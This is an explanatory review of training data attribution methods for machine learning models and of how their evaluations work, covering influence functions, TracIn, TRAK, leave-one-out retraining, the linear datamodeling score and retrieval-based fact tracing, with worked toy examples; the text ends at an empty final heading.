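# Evaluating training data attribution: why it has lagged behind the methods, and why its metrics cannot be compared

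## What is training data attribution, and what could make an attribution correct?

Training data attribution (TDA) assigns each example in a model's training set a score for its contribution to something the model does. That behaviour might be a single prediction, a generated passage, or the loss on a test input, which measures how badly the model does on that input. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews uses that include choosing training data, tracing generated content for copyright purposes, and finding where a language model picked up a factual claim.

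A case of the last kind comes from Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They took mT5, a language model that had already gone through its general training, and trained it further ("fine-tuned" it) on Wikipedia sentences, each with a word or phrase blanked out for the model to fill in. One of their queries was "Mishal Husain works for ___", with the BBC as the answer. TracIn, one of the attribution methods they tested, put these sentences at the top of its ranking:

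| Rank | Training sentence, paraphrased (blanked words in italics) | States the fact, by the dataset's labels? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In late 2005 the *BBC* showed a series of Star Spell, with Mishal Husain as its new word pronouncer | Yes |
| 2 | Tasneem Zehra Husain, a Pakistani *theoretical physicist*, teaches at a university in Lahore | No |
| 3 | Abdul Aziz Bin Dato Haji Husain comes from Kuching in Sarawak, *Malaysia* | No |

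The second and third sentences are about other people with the surname Husain, so they give no evidence about Mishal Husain's employer. But they may well have changed what the model does with the name. Whether they are mistakes depends on what the ranking was supposed to find. Even the "yes" in the first row is a little generous, since the sentence only puts Husain on a BBC programme and leaves the reader to infer that she works for the BBC.

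Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, give a formal definition, and Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, a paper on an evaluation toolkit, use nearly the same one. Write the training set as an ordered list S = {z₁, …, zₙ}, and let f(z; θ) be a number that summarises what a model with parameters θ does on the query z. An attribution method is then a function

τ : Z × Zⁿ → ℝⁿ

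where Z is the set of all possible examples. A query and a training set go in, and n real numbers come out, one for each training example. By the usual reading, which Deng and colleagues set out, a larger absolute value means a stronger influence, a positive sign means that the example reinforces the behaviour, and a negative sign means that it works against it. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list like the one above.

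This definition specifies the form of the answer but not what it means. Park and colleagues ask that a score indicate an example's "importance", and they define that word only through the test they go on to propose. Even a function that never uses the model can satisfy the definition. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It returns one number per document, as any attribution method does, and researchers often use it as a baseline.

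### The families of methods

**Influence functions** estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The score of training example zᵢ for query z is

τ(z)ᵢ = ∇f(z; θ\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ; θ\*)

where θ\* stands for the trained parameters and L for the training loss. (Some papers put a minus sign in front.) It is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement of the fitted parameters: a long one where the loss surface is flat, a short one where it is steep and the rest of the data hold the parameters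 in place. The first factor is the gradient of the query's output, so the product counts only movement that matters to the query.

Removing an example means adding −1/n to its existing weight of 1/n, so the predicted change in f is this score divided by n. For example, suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 2, 4 and 9 by least squares, with loss ½(θ − z)². The best fit is 5, H is 1, and the gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that dropping the 9 moves θ by −4/3, to about 3.67, but refitting gives 3. The error comes from treating a whole removal as an infinitesimal change in weight, and in this example it shrinks as the dataset grows.

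The derivation is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and a model trained to that point. Deep networks usually satisfy neither assumption. H may also have no inverse, and with billions of parameters it is too large to store. Practitioners therefore add a damping constant to H or replace it with a matrix that is easier to invert. EK-FAC, LoGra and TrackStar are methods of this type that approximate H in different ways.

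**TracIn** follows the training run instead of analysing the final model. When the model takes a training step on an example, the dot product of that example's gradient and the query's gradient approximates how much the step lowers the query's loss. TracIn adds up these products over the run. In practice it uses a few saved checkpoints (Akyürek and colleagues used three), and many versions scale all gradients to the same length because examples with large gradients otherwise dominate every ranking. Grad-Dot is a simpler version that uses only the final checkpoint. MAGIC, which is included in the open-source library that *Bergson* (2026) describes, is among the methods that need the most compute. It backpropagates through the entire training process to find how the output depends on the weight of each training example.

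**TRAK** replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters and represents each training example by a gradient vector. Random projection shrinks each vector to a few thousand numbers, and a known formula for logistic regression then estimates the effect of leaving each example out. Park and colleagues average the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and set the smallest scores to zero. They wanted a substitute that needs less computation than datamodels, a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets and fits the scores to their outputs by regression. Deng and colleagues class TRAK as a variant of the influence function.

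**Representation similarity** compares the model's internal activations on the query with its activations on each training example, usually by cosine similarity, and ranks the closest examples highest. It uses no gradients and does not estimate how training on those examples changed the model. Akyürek and colleagues concede that it has a weaker theoretical basis.

### What a score could be right about

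Under one standard, an attribution score is correct if it matches the training example's counterfactual effect. This effect is the change in the model's output on the query when the model is retrained from scratch without the example. Leave-one-out (LOO) tests apply this standard to single examples, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) applies it to random subsets of the training data.

Two training runs on identical data can give different models, so the effect of removing data has to be averaged over runs. If twenty documents state the same fact, deleting any one of them may change nothing. The correct leave-one-out score for each is then close to zero, even though deleting all twenty might erase the fact. Most methods nevertheless predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores, an assumption that *Bergson* states explicitly. The same paper notes that Shapley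 values, which average an example's effect over all possible subsets, would solve the problem exactly but require 2ⁿ training runs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) instead predicts the output for a whole subset directly, because sums can lose joint effects.

Retraining may also be impossible for someone who has downloaded a finished model. For that situation, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a different target, the finished model's sensitivity to the example. Their reference procedure trains the model further from its final parameters, once on the full dataset and once without the example, then averages the difference between the two outputs over random training orders. The run on the full dataset is necessary because most networks have not fully converged, so further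 training changes the output even when the data stay the same.

Wei and colleagues show mathematically that Grad-Dot and influence functions approximate this further training, and they argue that such methods suit this target better than the retraining one. Their experiments on tabular, image and text data only partially support the argument. Grad-Dot and similar methods sometimes matched further training well at first, but less well as the training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched it as well as the simpler methods did at their best.

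Someone checking a claim wants a document that states it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, which concerns the data that caused the output. Whether a document states a fact does not depend on the model, and a search engine can find such a document. The terms can mislead because papers use them differently. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) reserve the word "attribution" for documents that support the fact and call the causal notion "influence".

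These standards pick out different documents. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small mT5 model on the dataset behind the Husain query, chose facts that it answered correctly, then deleted selected texts and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 12% when they deleted the texts labelled as stating the facts, and by 34% when they deleted the texts that TRAK ranked highest. Labelling errors may explain some of the gap, but Park and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. A model can also learn a fact from texts that don't state it. It can combine two facts from separate texts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, or learn a pattern from an unrelated case, such as working out from a sentence about Bulgarians that a person from Korea is Korean.

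Chang and colleagues found a similar split in a model with 8 billion parameters. To test the finished model's sensitivity to a sentence, they trained it on that sentence for one extra step and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Sentences that state the fact raised the probability by 0.52% on average, and TrackStar's top choices raised it by 0.90%. Some of TrackStar's choices resemble the stray Husains. For a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on associations between names and nationalities when it has learned little about a person. If so, the passage could be a reasonable causal attribution even though it is useless as a citation. Larger models and longer training brought TrackStar's choices closer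 to the documents that state the fact, but a gap remained.

A single score can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. mT5's original training data included all of Wikipedia, so some of the sentences that Akyürek and colleagues used for fine-tuning stated facts the model had already learned. Suppose a method gives such a sentence a score near zero. The score is right about the counterfactual effect, because fine-tuning again without the sentence would leave the answer unchanged. It is also right about sensitivity, because training on the sentence again barely changes a model that already gives the answer with confidence. But it is wrong as a guide to content, because the sentence states the answer to the query. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation. To limit it, they based their main results on queries that the model failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly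 afterwards.

That filter does not remove every near-zero score, for a reason that distinguishes the two causal standards. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of the usual training loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. At p = 0.99 that factor is 0.01, and the gradient almost vanishes. But p can be that high at the end of training whether the model already knew a fact or learned it from the document being scored. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source. Scores based on the usual loss ranked one of these documents 582nd out of 1,000, but it ranked first when they used a loss without the 1 − p factor. So a near-zero score may describe the finished model accurately even when the document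 taught the model the fact.

Some researchers would instead judge attribution by its usefulness, which adds another standard to those already in use. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the scores should be judged by whether they improve decisions about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

New attribution methods keep appearing, but Bareeva and colleagues complain that researchers have put limited effort into evaluating them. Different groups built the existing tests separately and on different assumptions, so results often cannot be compared across studies.

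## How do tests that retrain the model work?

If an attribution score should match a counterfactual effect, the obvious check is to change the training data, retrain the model and see how its output on the query changes. Leave-one-out retraining and the linear datamodeling score do this, as do two tests that delete the examples the attribution method ranks highest.

All of these tests need a number f that summarises the model's behaviour on the query. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin for classifiers (how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others), the absolute error for regression and the loss for language models. Loss can be a poor measure of what a user sees. Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training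 Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change in such a model's loss need not show up in the image. It therefore defines the influence of a training image by comparing the model with a copy retrained without that image. The measure is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on noisy versions of the generated image. It is never negative, so it gives the size of an influence but not its direction.

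### Leaving out one example

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining follows the definition of a counterfactual effect most literally:

1. Train the model on the full training set S with several retraining seeds, and average its output on the query.
2. Delete one example zᵢ, train again from scratch with the same settings, and average the output in the same way.
3. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 2. The difference is the example's LOO effect.
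4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every training example, or for a sample of them.
5. Correlate the LOO effects with the changes that the method's scores predict.

In symbols, the effect is

Δᵢ = E[f(z; θ(S∖{zᵢ}, ξ))] − E[f(z; θ(S, ξ))]

where θ(S, ξ) stands for the parameters that training on S produces, ξ for the random choices of one run, and E for the average over those choices.

For step 5, *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library for attribution, uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predicted and actual results fit a straight line. The correlation is unaffected if every prediction is too large or too small by the same factor. In the earlier example of fitting one number to the data 2, 4 and 9, influence functions predict that deleting each point in turn will move the fit by +1, +1/3 and −4/3. Refitting moves it by +1.5, +0.5 and −2. Every prediction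 is a third too small, but the correlation is still 1.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) together with TRAK, and it is the test through which they define an example's "importance". By November 2026, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, could call it a standard metric. Bae and colleagues give the procedure:

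1. Draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train the model from scratch on each subset with several seeds, and average its output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted sum and again by retrained output. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings.
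5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many queries, reusing the retrained models, and average the correlations.

For one query z, the formula is

LDS(τ, z) = ρ( (F(S₁), …, F(S_M)), (G(S₁), …, G(S_M)) )

with F(Sⱼ) = E[f(z; θ(Sⱼ, ξ))] and G(Sⱼ) = Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over the examples i in Sⱼ. F is the averaged output after retraining, G is the prediction and ρ is the Spearman correlation. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, usually containing half of the training data, and up to 2,000 queries. Such settings affect the result.

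For a toy case, suppose there are four training examples with scores 3, 1, −1 and 0. There are six subsets of size two:

| Subset | Predicted sum | Rank | Retrained output | Rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3, 4 | −1 | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |

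When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1)), where d is the rank difference. Here Σd² is 2 and M is 6, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. The LDS depends only on rank order, so it would stay the same if the output for examples 1 and 2 were 200 instead of 2.0.

The method loses the remaining 0.06 because it puts two subsets in the wrong order, and no other scores would bring the LDS up to 1. With example 1 in the subset, replacing example 3 with example 4 raises the output from 1.1 to 1.3. With example 2 in the subset, the same replacement lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4. A method that gives each example one fixed score has to predict a change in the same direction both times.

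### Deleting the examples that a method ranks highest

LDS depends on all the scores at once. Someone who wants to know which few examples produced a prediction cares mainly about the top of the ranking, and removal tests concentrate on that part. The simpler version measures how much the output changes:

1. Rank the training examples by their scores for the query, and select the k with the largest positive scores.
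2. Delete them and retrain from scratch with several seeds.
3. Measure how far the output on the query has moved from its value under full training.
4. Delete k examples at random instead, retrain, and compare the two changes.

Park and colleagues ran a test of this kind on mT5, but they deleted the texts labelled as stating the facts instead of texts chosen at random.

The brittleness test counts how many of the top-ranked examples have to go before the prediction flips. Bae and colleagues ran it on classifiers as follows:

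1. Train on the full dataset with five seeds, and pick 100 test examples that the model classifies correctly every time.
2. Fix a series of increasing removal sizes. Bae and colleagues used six.
3. For one test example, delete as many of the method's top-ranked training examples as the smallest size allows. Retrain with three seeds and check whether the model now misclassifies the test example on average.
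4. If it does, record the size and stop. Otherwise move on to the next size.
5. After doing this for all 100 test examples, report the fraction that flipped at or below each size.

A better method flips more predictions with fewer deletions. For their random baseline, Bae and colleagues deleted training examples from the test example's own class, which is a harder comparison than deleting from the whole dataset. Singla and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest removal that flips a prediction by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of candidate sizes, while Ilyas and colleagues (2022) use eight removal sizes and 20 seeds. Bisection works only if a flipped prediction stays flipped as more examples are removed, which the stopping rule in step 4 also assumes.

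Removal tests need new training runs for each method and query because the method's ranking determines which training examples the evaluator deletes. LDS uses random subsets, so the evaluator can reuse one set of retrained models for every method.

### What sums and single removals miss

Suppose two training sentences both say that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and two others say that Giza is in Egypt. Let the output be 1 if the model can answer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt, and 0 otherwise. The model needs at least one sentence from each pair to answer this. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses an abstract version of this example.

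Every leave-one-out effect is zero, because the duplicate of the deleted sentence is still there. Deleting both Giza sentences takes the output from 1 to 0, but this can't be inferred from the leave-one-out effects, even though they are correct.

LDS fails in a different way. The four sentences play identical roles, so a fair method gives them equal scores, such as Shapley values of ¼ each. Every subset of two sentences then has a predicted sum of ½, but the actual output is 1 for four of the six subsets and 0 for the two that consist of duplicates. The Spearman correlation is undefined because the predictions don't vary.

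Unequal scores cannot fix the ranking. The two subsets made of duplicates contain all four sentences between them, so their predicted sums add up to the total of all four scores. The predicted sums of {1, 3} and {2, 4} add up to the same total. The duplicate subsets therefore cannot both rank below {1, 3} and {2, 4}, although they do in the real outputs.

The brittleness test does detect the joint effect, but the result depends on how the method orders examples of equal importance. Two deletions flip the answer if both Giza sentences come first, but it takes three if the ranking alternates between the pairs.

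The problem applies to any method whose scores stay fixed while the subset changes. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* proves that such scores give an example the same predicted contribution whatever other data are present. This is true of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK when an evaluator adds up their scores. Recomputing the scores for every subset would avoid the problem, but LDS does not recompute them.

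The same paper measured how much information the summing loses, using small transformers that learned chains of arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in eight groups. Each chain needed three kinds of step, and two groups taught each kind. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of many subsets of the groups, then fitted several statistical models to predict the outcome from which groups were present. They ranked unseen subsets of four groups in two ways, by the fitted model's prediction and by the sum of the Shapley values computed from that model. The table gives the rank correlation of each with the real outcomes.

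| Fitted model | Its own predictions | Summed scores (LDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Quadratic, which includes effects of pairs | 0.730 | 0.377 |
| Radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a flexible non-linear model | 0.738 | 0.386 |
| Tensor train, one of the paper's new models | 0.697 | 0.358 |

The linear model has no joint effects to remove, so its two figures are the same. The other models' correlations fall by about half. In a harder task with twelve groups, the tensor train model's correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.031, though no model predicted well on that task.

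The table shows that a low LDS can come from adding the scores up, even when the model they were computed from predicts well. However, the task was built to contain strong joint effects, and the eight-group figures come from a single training seed. The scores are also Shapley values of fitted models, so the table does not show how influence functions or TRAK would do on this task.

Joint effects mattered less in a more ordinary setting. When the same paper fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of documents about sports and music, a linear model explained 58% of the variance in unseen outcomes and one of the tensor models explained 67%. The importance of joint effects can also change during training. In a small arithmetic experiment that covered all 256 subsets of eight groups, the share of variance that no additive prediction could explain reached about 66% at one stage, then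 fell to about 22% by the end. In the pyramid example, that share is 43% across all sixteen subsets. The best additive prediction explains the other 57% just by counting sentences, which doesn't help under LDS because its subsets are all the same size.

The best evidence for adding scores comes from MAGIC, which computes its scores for a query once, then predicts the effect of any removal by adding up the scores of the removed examples (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested these predictions by deleting random sets of 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, while earlier methods reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

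This is compatible with the pyramid example. Deleting a random 1% of the data removes both copies of a given sentence about once in 10,000 draws, but deleting a random half removes both about a quarter of the time. Additive scores can be almost exact for small random deletions and still fail when someone deliberately removes every document that states a fact. MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the examples' weights. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard procedures don't, and that no additive method can predict well for those. They use smooth versions instead.

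### Why did single removals give such low correlations?

In 2024, Bae and colleagues computed LDS for several subset sizes, from small fractions of the data up to the full training set minus one example, the case that defines the counterfactual effect. Correlations for all methods dropped sharply at that last size. Bae and colleagues attributed the drop to the measurement rather than the methods. Removing one example from a large dataset usually changes the output very little, and random variation between training runs can be larger than that change. They cited earlier studies that had found the same problem, and they used subsets of half the data for their other LDS comparisons.

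The *dattri* benchmark later that year, in which Deng and colleagues tested nine methods, fits this explanation. With logistic regression, all nine beat random scores on the LOO test. Its loss is convex, so retraining leads back to essentially the same solution and a small effect stays visible. With neural networks, none of the methods beat random scores on the LOO test, although six did on LDS.

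Later work tried to deal with the noise. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that only changes to the data affect the output. The result then describes how one particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas an average over seeds describes how a new model trained on that data would behave on average. Vary and colleagues keep the average as their target, estimate the noise from repeated runs and correct the score for it.

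MAGIC's high correlations show that the effects of small removals can be predicted, though Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at a time and did not repeat the single-example test. Their results also complicate the explanation based on noise, because the earlier methods still reached a correlation of only 0.25 on the image classifier without training noise. Either those methods predict poorly, or they predict average behaviour, which is a weak guide to a particular run.

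Redundant data can also make single removals uninformative, even without noise. In the twelve-group task from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, every exact LOO effect is zero because another group always supplies the same step. The paper compares scores by using each to choose four groups that would together teach a complete chain. Choosing by exact LOO effects succeeded in 10% of cases, and choosing at random succeeded in 5%. Choosing with a model that included interactions among up to three groups succeeded every time.

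### Further training when only the finished model is available

All the tests so far require the original training procedure. For people who have only the finished model, Wei and colleagues proposed further training as the gold standard, in work that they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their reference value for training example zᵢ is

aᵢ = E[ f(z; θ_f + Δθ(S∖{zᵢ}, ξ)) − f(z; θ_f + Δθ(S, ξ)) ]

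where θ_f stands for the finished model's parameters and Δθ for the change that further training makes to them. The formula looks like the LOO effect, except that both runs start from the finished model instead of from scratch.

Because the starting point is different, Wei and colleagues speak of the model's sensitivity to an example rather than the example's contribution. In the one-number fit to 2, 4 and 9, the finished value is 5. If we drop the 9 and continue by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, the value is 4.6 after one step and about 3.2 after ten. It eventually reaches 3, the value that refitting from scratch would give. With the full data, it stays at 5. In this convex case, further training measures a small part of the retraining effect at first and all of it in the end.

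Neural networks have no such guarantee. Training on the remaining data may never erase a fact that the model learned from the deleted example, so a low aᵢ is weak evidence that the example played no part in training.

Earlier researchers, including Koh and Liang, had also used extra training as a reference. Bae and colleagues objected that the result may reflect the extra training steps rather than the missing example. Subtracting the second term in the formula is meant to address this objection.

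In practice, the subtraction left an error on some datasets that varied from one pass through the data to the next. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average output over all the runs that left out an example. This makes their reference values relative, so a value of zero means that leaving out the example had the same effect as leaving out an average one, not that it had no effect.

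They left out 100 examples, one at a time, for each tabular dataset and 50 for the image and text datasets, and averaged the results over 100 random training orders. To leave an example out, they subtracted a small share of its loss from every batch, which spreads the removal evenly over the training run. They then compared the reference values with each method's scores by cosine similarity, which depends on the signs and relative sizes of the values but not on their overall scale.

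The match was much weaker for images and text than for tabular data, and Wei and colleagues concede that for the image and text models the methods may not resemble further training. Averaging over more training orders brought the reference closer to the methods' scores, with most of the gain in the first 10 or 20 orders. They take this as support for averaging, but it is weak support, because a gold standard for judging the methods should not be justified by its agreement with them. A better reason to average, which they also give, is that the order of the training data is arbitrary.

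They do not specify how long the further training should last. This choice can affect which method looks best, because only some of the methods still performed well as the training continued.

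## How do tests that avoid retraining work?

Large models need tests that work with a single trained model. For *LoRIF*, a paper on compressing the gradients used in influence functions, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained 500 models to compute LDS for GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. They could not do this for the other models they study, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

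In some of these tests, the evaluator plants something in the training data and so knows in advance which examples a good method should find. The evaluator trains one model and can use it to test every attribution method. Bareeva and colleagues, whose quanda toolkit implements many of the tests, ran five of them using two altered copies of Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, and one image classifier for each copy.

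### Finding wrong labels

To test the detection of mislabelled data, the evaluator changes some labels on purpose (30% of them in Bareeva and colleagues' version) and trains a model. The attribution method then computes each training example's self-influence, the score the example receives when it is also the query. For influence functions, this is

τ(zᵢ)ᵢ = ∇L(zᵢ; θ\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ; θ\*)

The evaluator goes down the ranking from the highest self-influence and counts how many of the changed labels it finds. The score is usually the area under a curve. If the curve plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of the dataset inspected, a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 0.85 when 30% of the labels are wrong. Deng and colleagues note that most studies instead use true and false positive rates, with which a perfect ranking scores 1.

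The test assumes that little else in the training data supports a wrong label. If a photo of a cat is labelled "lorry" and no other training image supports that label, deleting the photo should greatly change the model's prediction for it.

Deng and colleagues nevertheless call the test's relevance to attribution "questionable", because it does not measure how a method ranks training examples against each other. With n training examples as queries, a method produces n² scores, and this test uses only the n scores between each example and itself. A method could get all the others wrong and still pass. Ranking the examples by their training loss would also find many wrong labels without any attribution, at least until the model has memorised them.

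Correct scores can also do badly. In the earlier fit of one number to 2, 4 and 9, the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4 and H is 1, so the self-influences are 9, 1 and 16. The measurement of 9 scores highest, but it could be a typing error or a genuine, unusual measurement. Deng and colleagues point out that self-influence also estimates memorisation, which Feldman and Zhang defined in 2020 as how much more often a model gets a training example right when that example was in its training data. A rare but correctly labelled photograph can score high on that measure. Conversely, when two copies of a photograph carry the same wrong label, the correct self-influence of both is close to zero, and the test counts two misses.

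### Matching the class

Same-class detection needs no altered data. For each test image, the evaluator checks whether the highest-scoring training example belongs to the right class, which in quanda's example code is the class the model predicted. The result is the share of test images that pass. Hanawa and colleagues (2021) used this test. The rationale is that training examples from the same class are more likely to help the model reach its decision.

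That is plausible on average, but the test covers only one training example per query. In the following invented case, a simple lookup scores higher than a perfectly correct method.

A classifier has a single weight w and outputs w·x, where x is one measured feature of an image. A positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The training set has two cats, at x = 2 and x = 3, and one dog, at x = −1. Least squares fits the weight, with a target of 1 for cats and −1 for dogs:

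w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = (2 + 3 + 1) / (4 + 9 + 1) = 6/14 ≈ 0.43

The query is a new cat at x = 2.1, so the output is 0.90. Refitting without each training example in turn gives these results:

| Example removed | Weight after refitting | Output on the query | Correct attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat at 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Cat at 3 | 0.60 | 1.26 | −0.36 |
| Dog at −1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

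Each example's score is how much the output drops when that example is removed. These scores are exact because the fit has a single solution and no training noise. The dog ranks first, so the correct method fails on this query. Matching the dog's target requires a weight of 1, while matching the cats' targets requires ½ and ⅓. Including the dog therefore makes the line steeper, which raises the output for cats.

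The ranking is the same for every cat, since the output is always w times x. The training dog also comes first for dogs, which the test counts as correct. So the correct method scores 50% on an equal mix of cats and dogs.

A nearest-neighbour lookup returns the training example whose x is closest to the query's. For the cat at 2.1, it returns the cat at 2. The lookup scores 100% as long as all the test cats lie above 0.5 and all the test dogs lie below it. It never uses the model's weight, so it would give the same answers if nobody had trained the model.

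It would take experiments to find out how often this happens in real networks, but the mechanism is ordinary. A classifier learns the boundary between classes, and examples from either side can help it do so.

### Hidden subclasses and planted shortcuts

In subclass detection, the evaluator merges several classes into one, trains a model on the merged labels, then checks whether the training example ranked highest for a test image comes from that image's original class. As before, the score is the share of test images that pass. Bareeva and colleagues merged all the kinds of cat in Tiny ImageNet into one class and all the kinds of dog into another.

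A method that returns any example with the right merged label no longer gets a perfect score, but one that only looks up visually similar images still can. The test also assumes that the model recognises each original class in a different way. A model that only has to tell cats from other things may use the same features for all cats, and a training image of a Persian could then have the greatest effect on its answer for a tabby. The original version of the test merges classes at random, which makes such shared features less likely.

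To test shortcut detection, the evaluator adds a misleading clue to some training images. Bareeva and colleagues put a yellow box on 20% of the pomegranate images, so that a model could learn to answer "pomegranate" whenever it detects the box. The queries are test images with the box, and the evaluator can leave out any where the model probably did not use the shortcut. A good method should rank the training images with boxes above all the others.

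The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of images retrieved so far that have the box, and recall is the share of all boxed images retrieved so far. This measure suits rare targets like these. Only about 100 of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images have the box, so a random ranking scores about 0.001.

Here the evaluator has a causal reason to expect the boxed images as the answer, because the model could only have learned the shortcut from them. But they taught it as a group, and deleting one boxed image out of 100 hardly weakens the shortcut. Exact leave-one-out effects may therefore be too small to put these images at the top, while a program that searches for yellow boxes would get a perfect score.

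### Properties that good scores should have

The mixed-datasets test resembles shortcut detection, although Bareeva and colleagues class it as a heuristic. The evaluator adds a small set of very different images to the training data and gives them all one existing label. Bareeva and colleagues added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball". When the model also labels a new panda sketch "basketball", the attribution method should rank the training sketches first. The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve. The test assumes that the two datasets look very different, so a method can easily score well just by telling drawings from photographs. A correct leave-one-out method has the same difficulty as before, because deleting any one sketch leaves 199 others.

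Model randomisation checks whether the attribution scores depend on the model at all. The evaluator replaces the trained weights with random ones, recomputes the scores, measures the Spearman correlation between the old and new scores for each query, and averages over queries. A lower average is better. A lookup that compares pixels fails with a correlation of 1 because it doesn't use the weights.

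A method that draws fresh random numbers every time would pass the randomisation test, with a correlation near zero, while correct scores may legitimately keep some correlation. In least-squares regression, for example, randomising the weights changes the errors but not the Hessian or the inputs, so part of an influence function's ranking can survive.

Top-k cardinality checks whether the scores depend on the query. The evaluator collects the k highest-ranked training examples for every query, counts how many different examples appear, and divides by the total number of places in the lists, which is 1,000 for 100 queries and k = 10. If the same ten examples fill every list, the ratio is 0.01, and if no example appears twice, it is 1.

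This can expose a real fault. Chang and colleagues found that methods which don't scale gradients to equal length often retrieve long, irrelevant passages, because these tend to have large gradients. But random scores would again do well, since they rarely pick the same example twice from a large dataset. A correct method would score lower if ten queries were about the same fact and the model had learned all ten answers from the same document.

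The random scores would fail the same-class detection test, and the pixel lookup would fail the randomisation test. But similarity between the model's internal representations could pass all three tests without estimating a counterfactual effect, because it depends on both the weights and the query and tends to match images of the same class.

### Retrieving documents that state a fact

For language models, a test called fact tracing uses the content of the training texts. The evaluator knows which texts state a fact and checks how high the attribution method ranks them. Chang and colleagues used 5,415 queries, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 sentences in the dataset state each fact.

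They report recall at 10 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Recall at 10 is the share of queries with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten. MRR is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence. If the first supporting sentences for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 50, recall at 10 is 2/3 and MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.42. Moving the first supporting sentence from rank 2 to rank 1 raises MRR far more than moving it from rank 50 to rank 10, but only the move to rank 10 changes recall at 10.

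Both numbers depend on the labels. Chang and colleagues labelled some sentences by matching the names in them, and they concede this slightly favours methods based on words. C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, has no such labels, so they had a language model judge whether a passage supported the fact. A manual check found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

Li and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the top result for each of 1,000 queries per model on a scale from 1 to 5. The scale measures how closely the result matches the query in topic and task, which is also how a good search engine ranks results.

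The test is sound if the user wants a source for a claim. As a test of causal influence, it relies on the assumption that models learn facts from texts that state them. A plausible cause, such as the biography of the other Alemayehu, therefore counts as a miss. BM25 does not use the model, yet it beat every gradient-based method in Chang and colleagues' retrieval tests.

### One more training step

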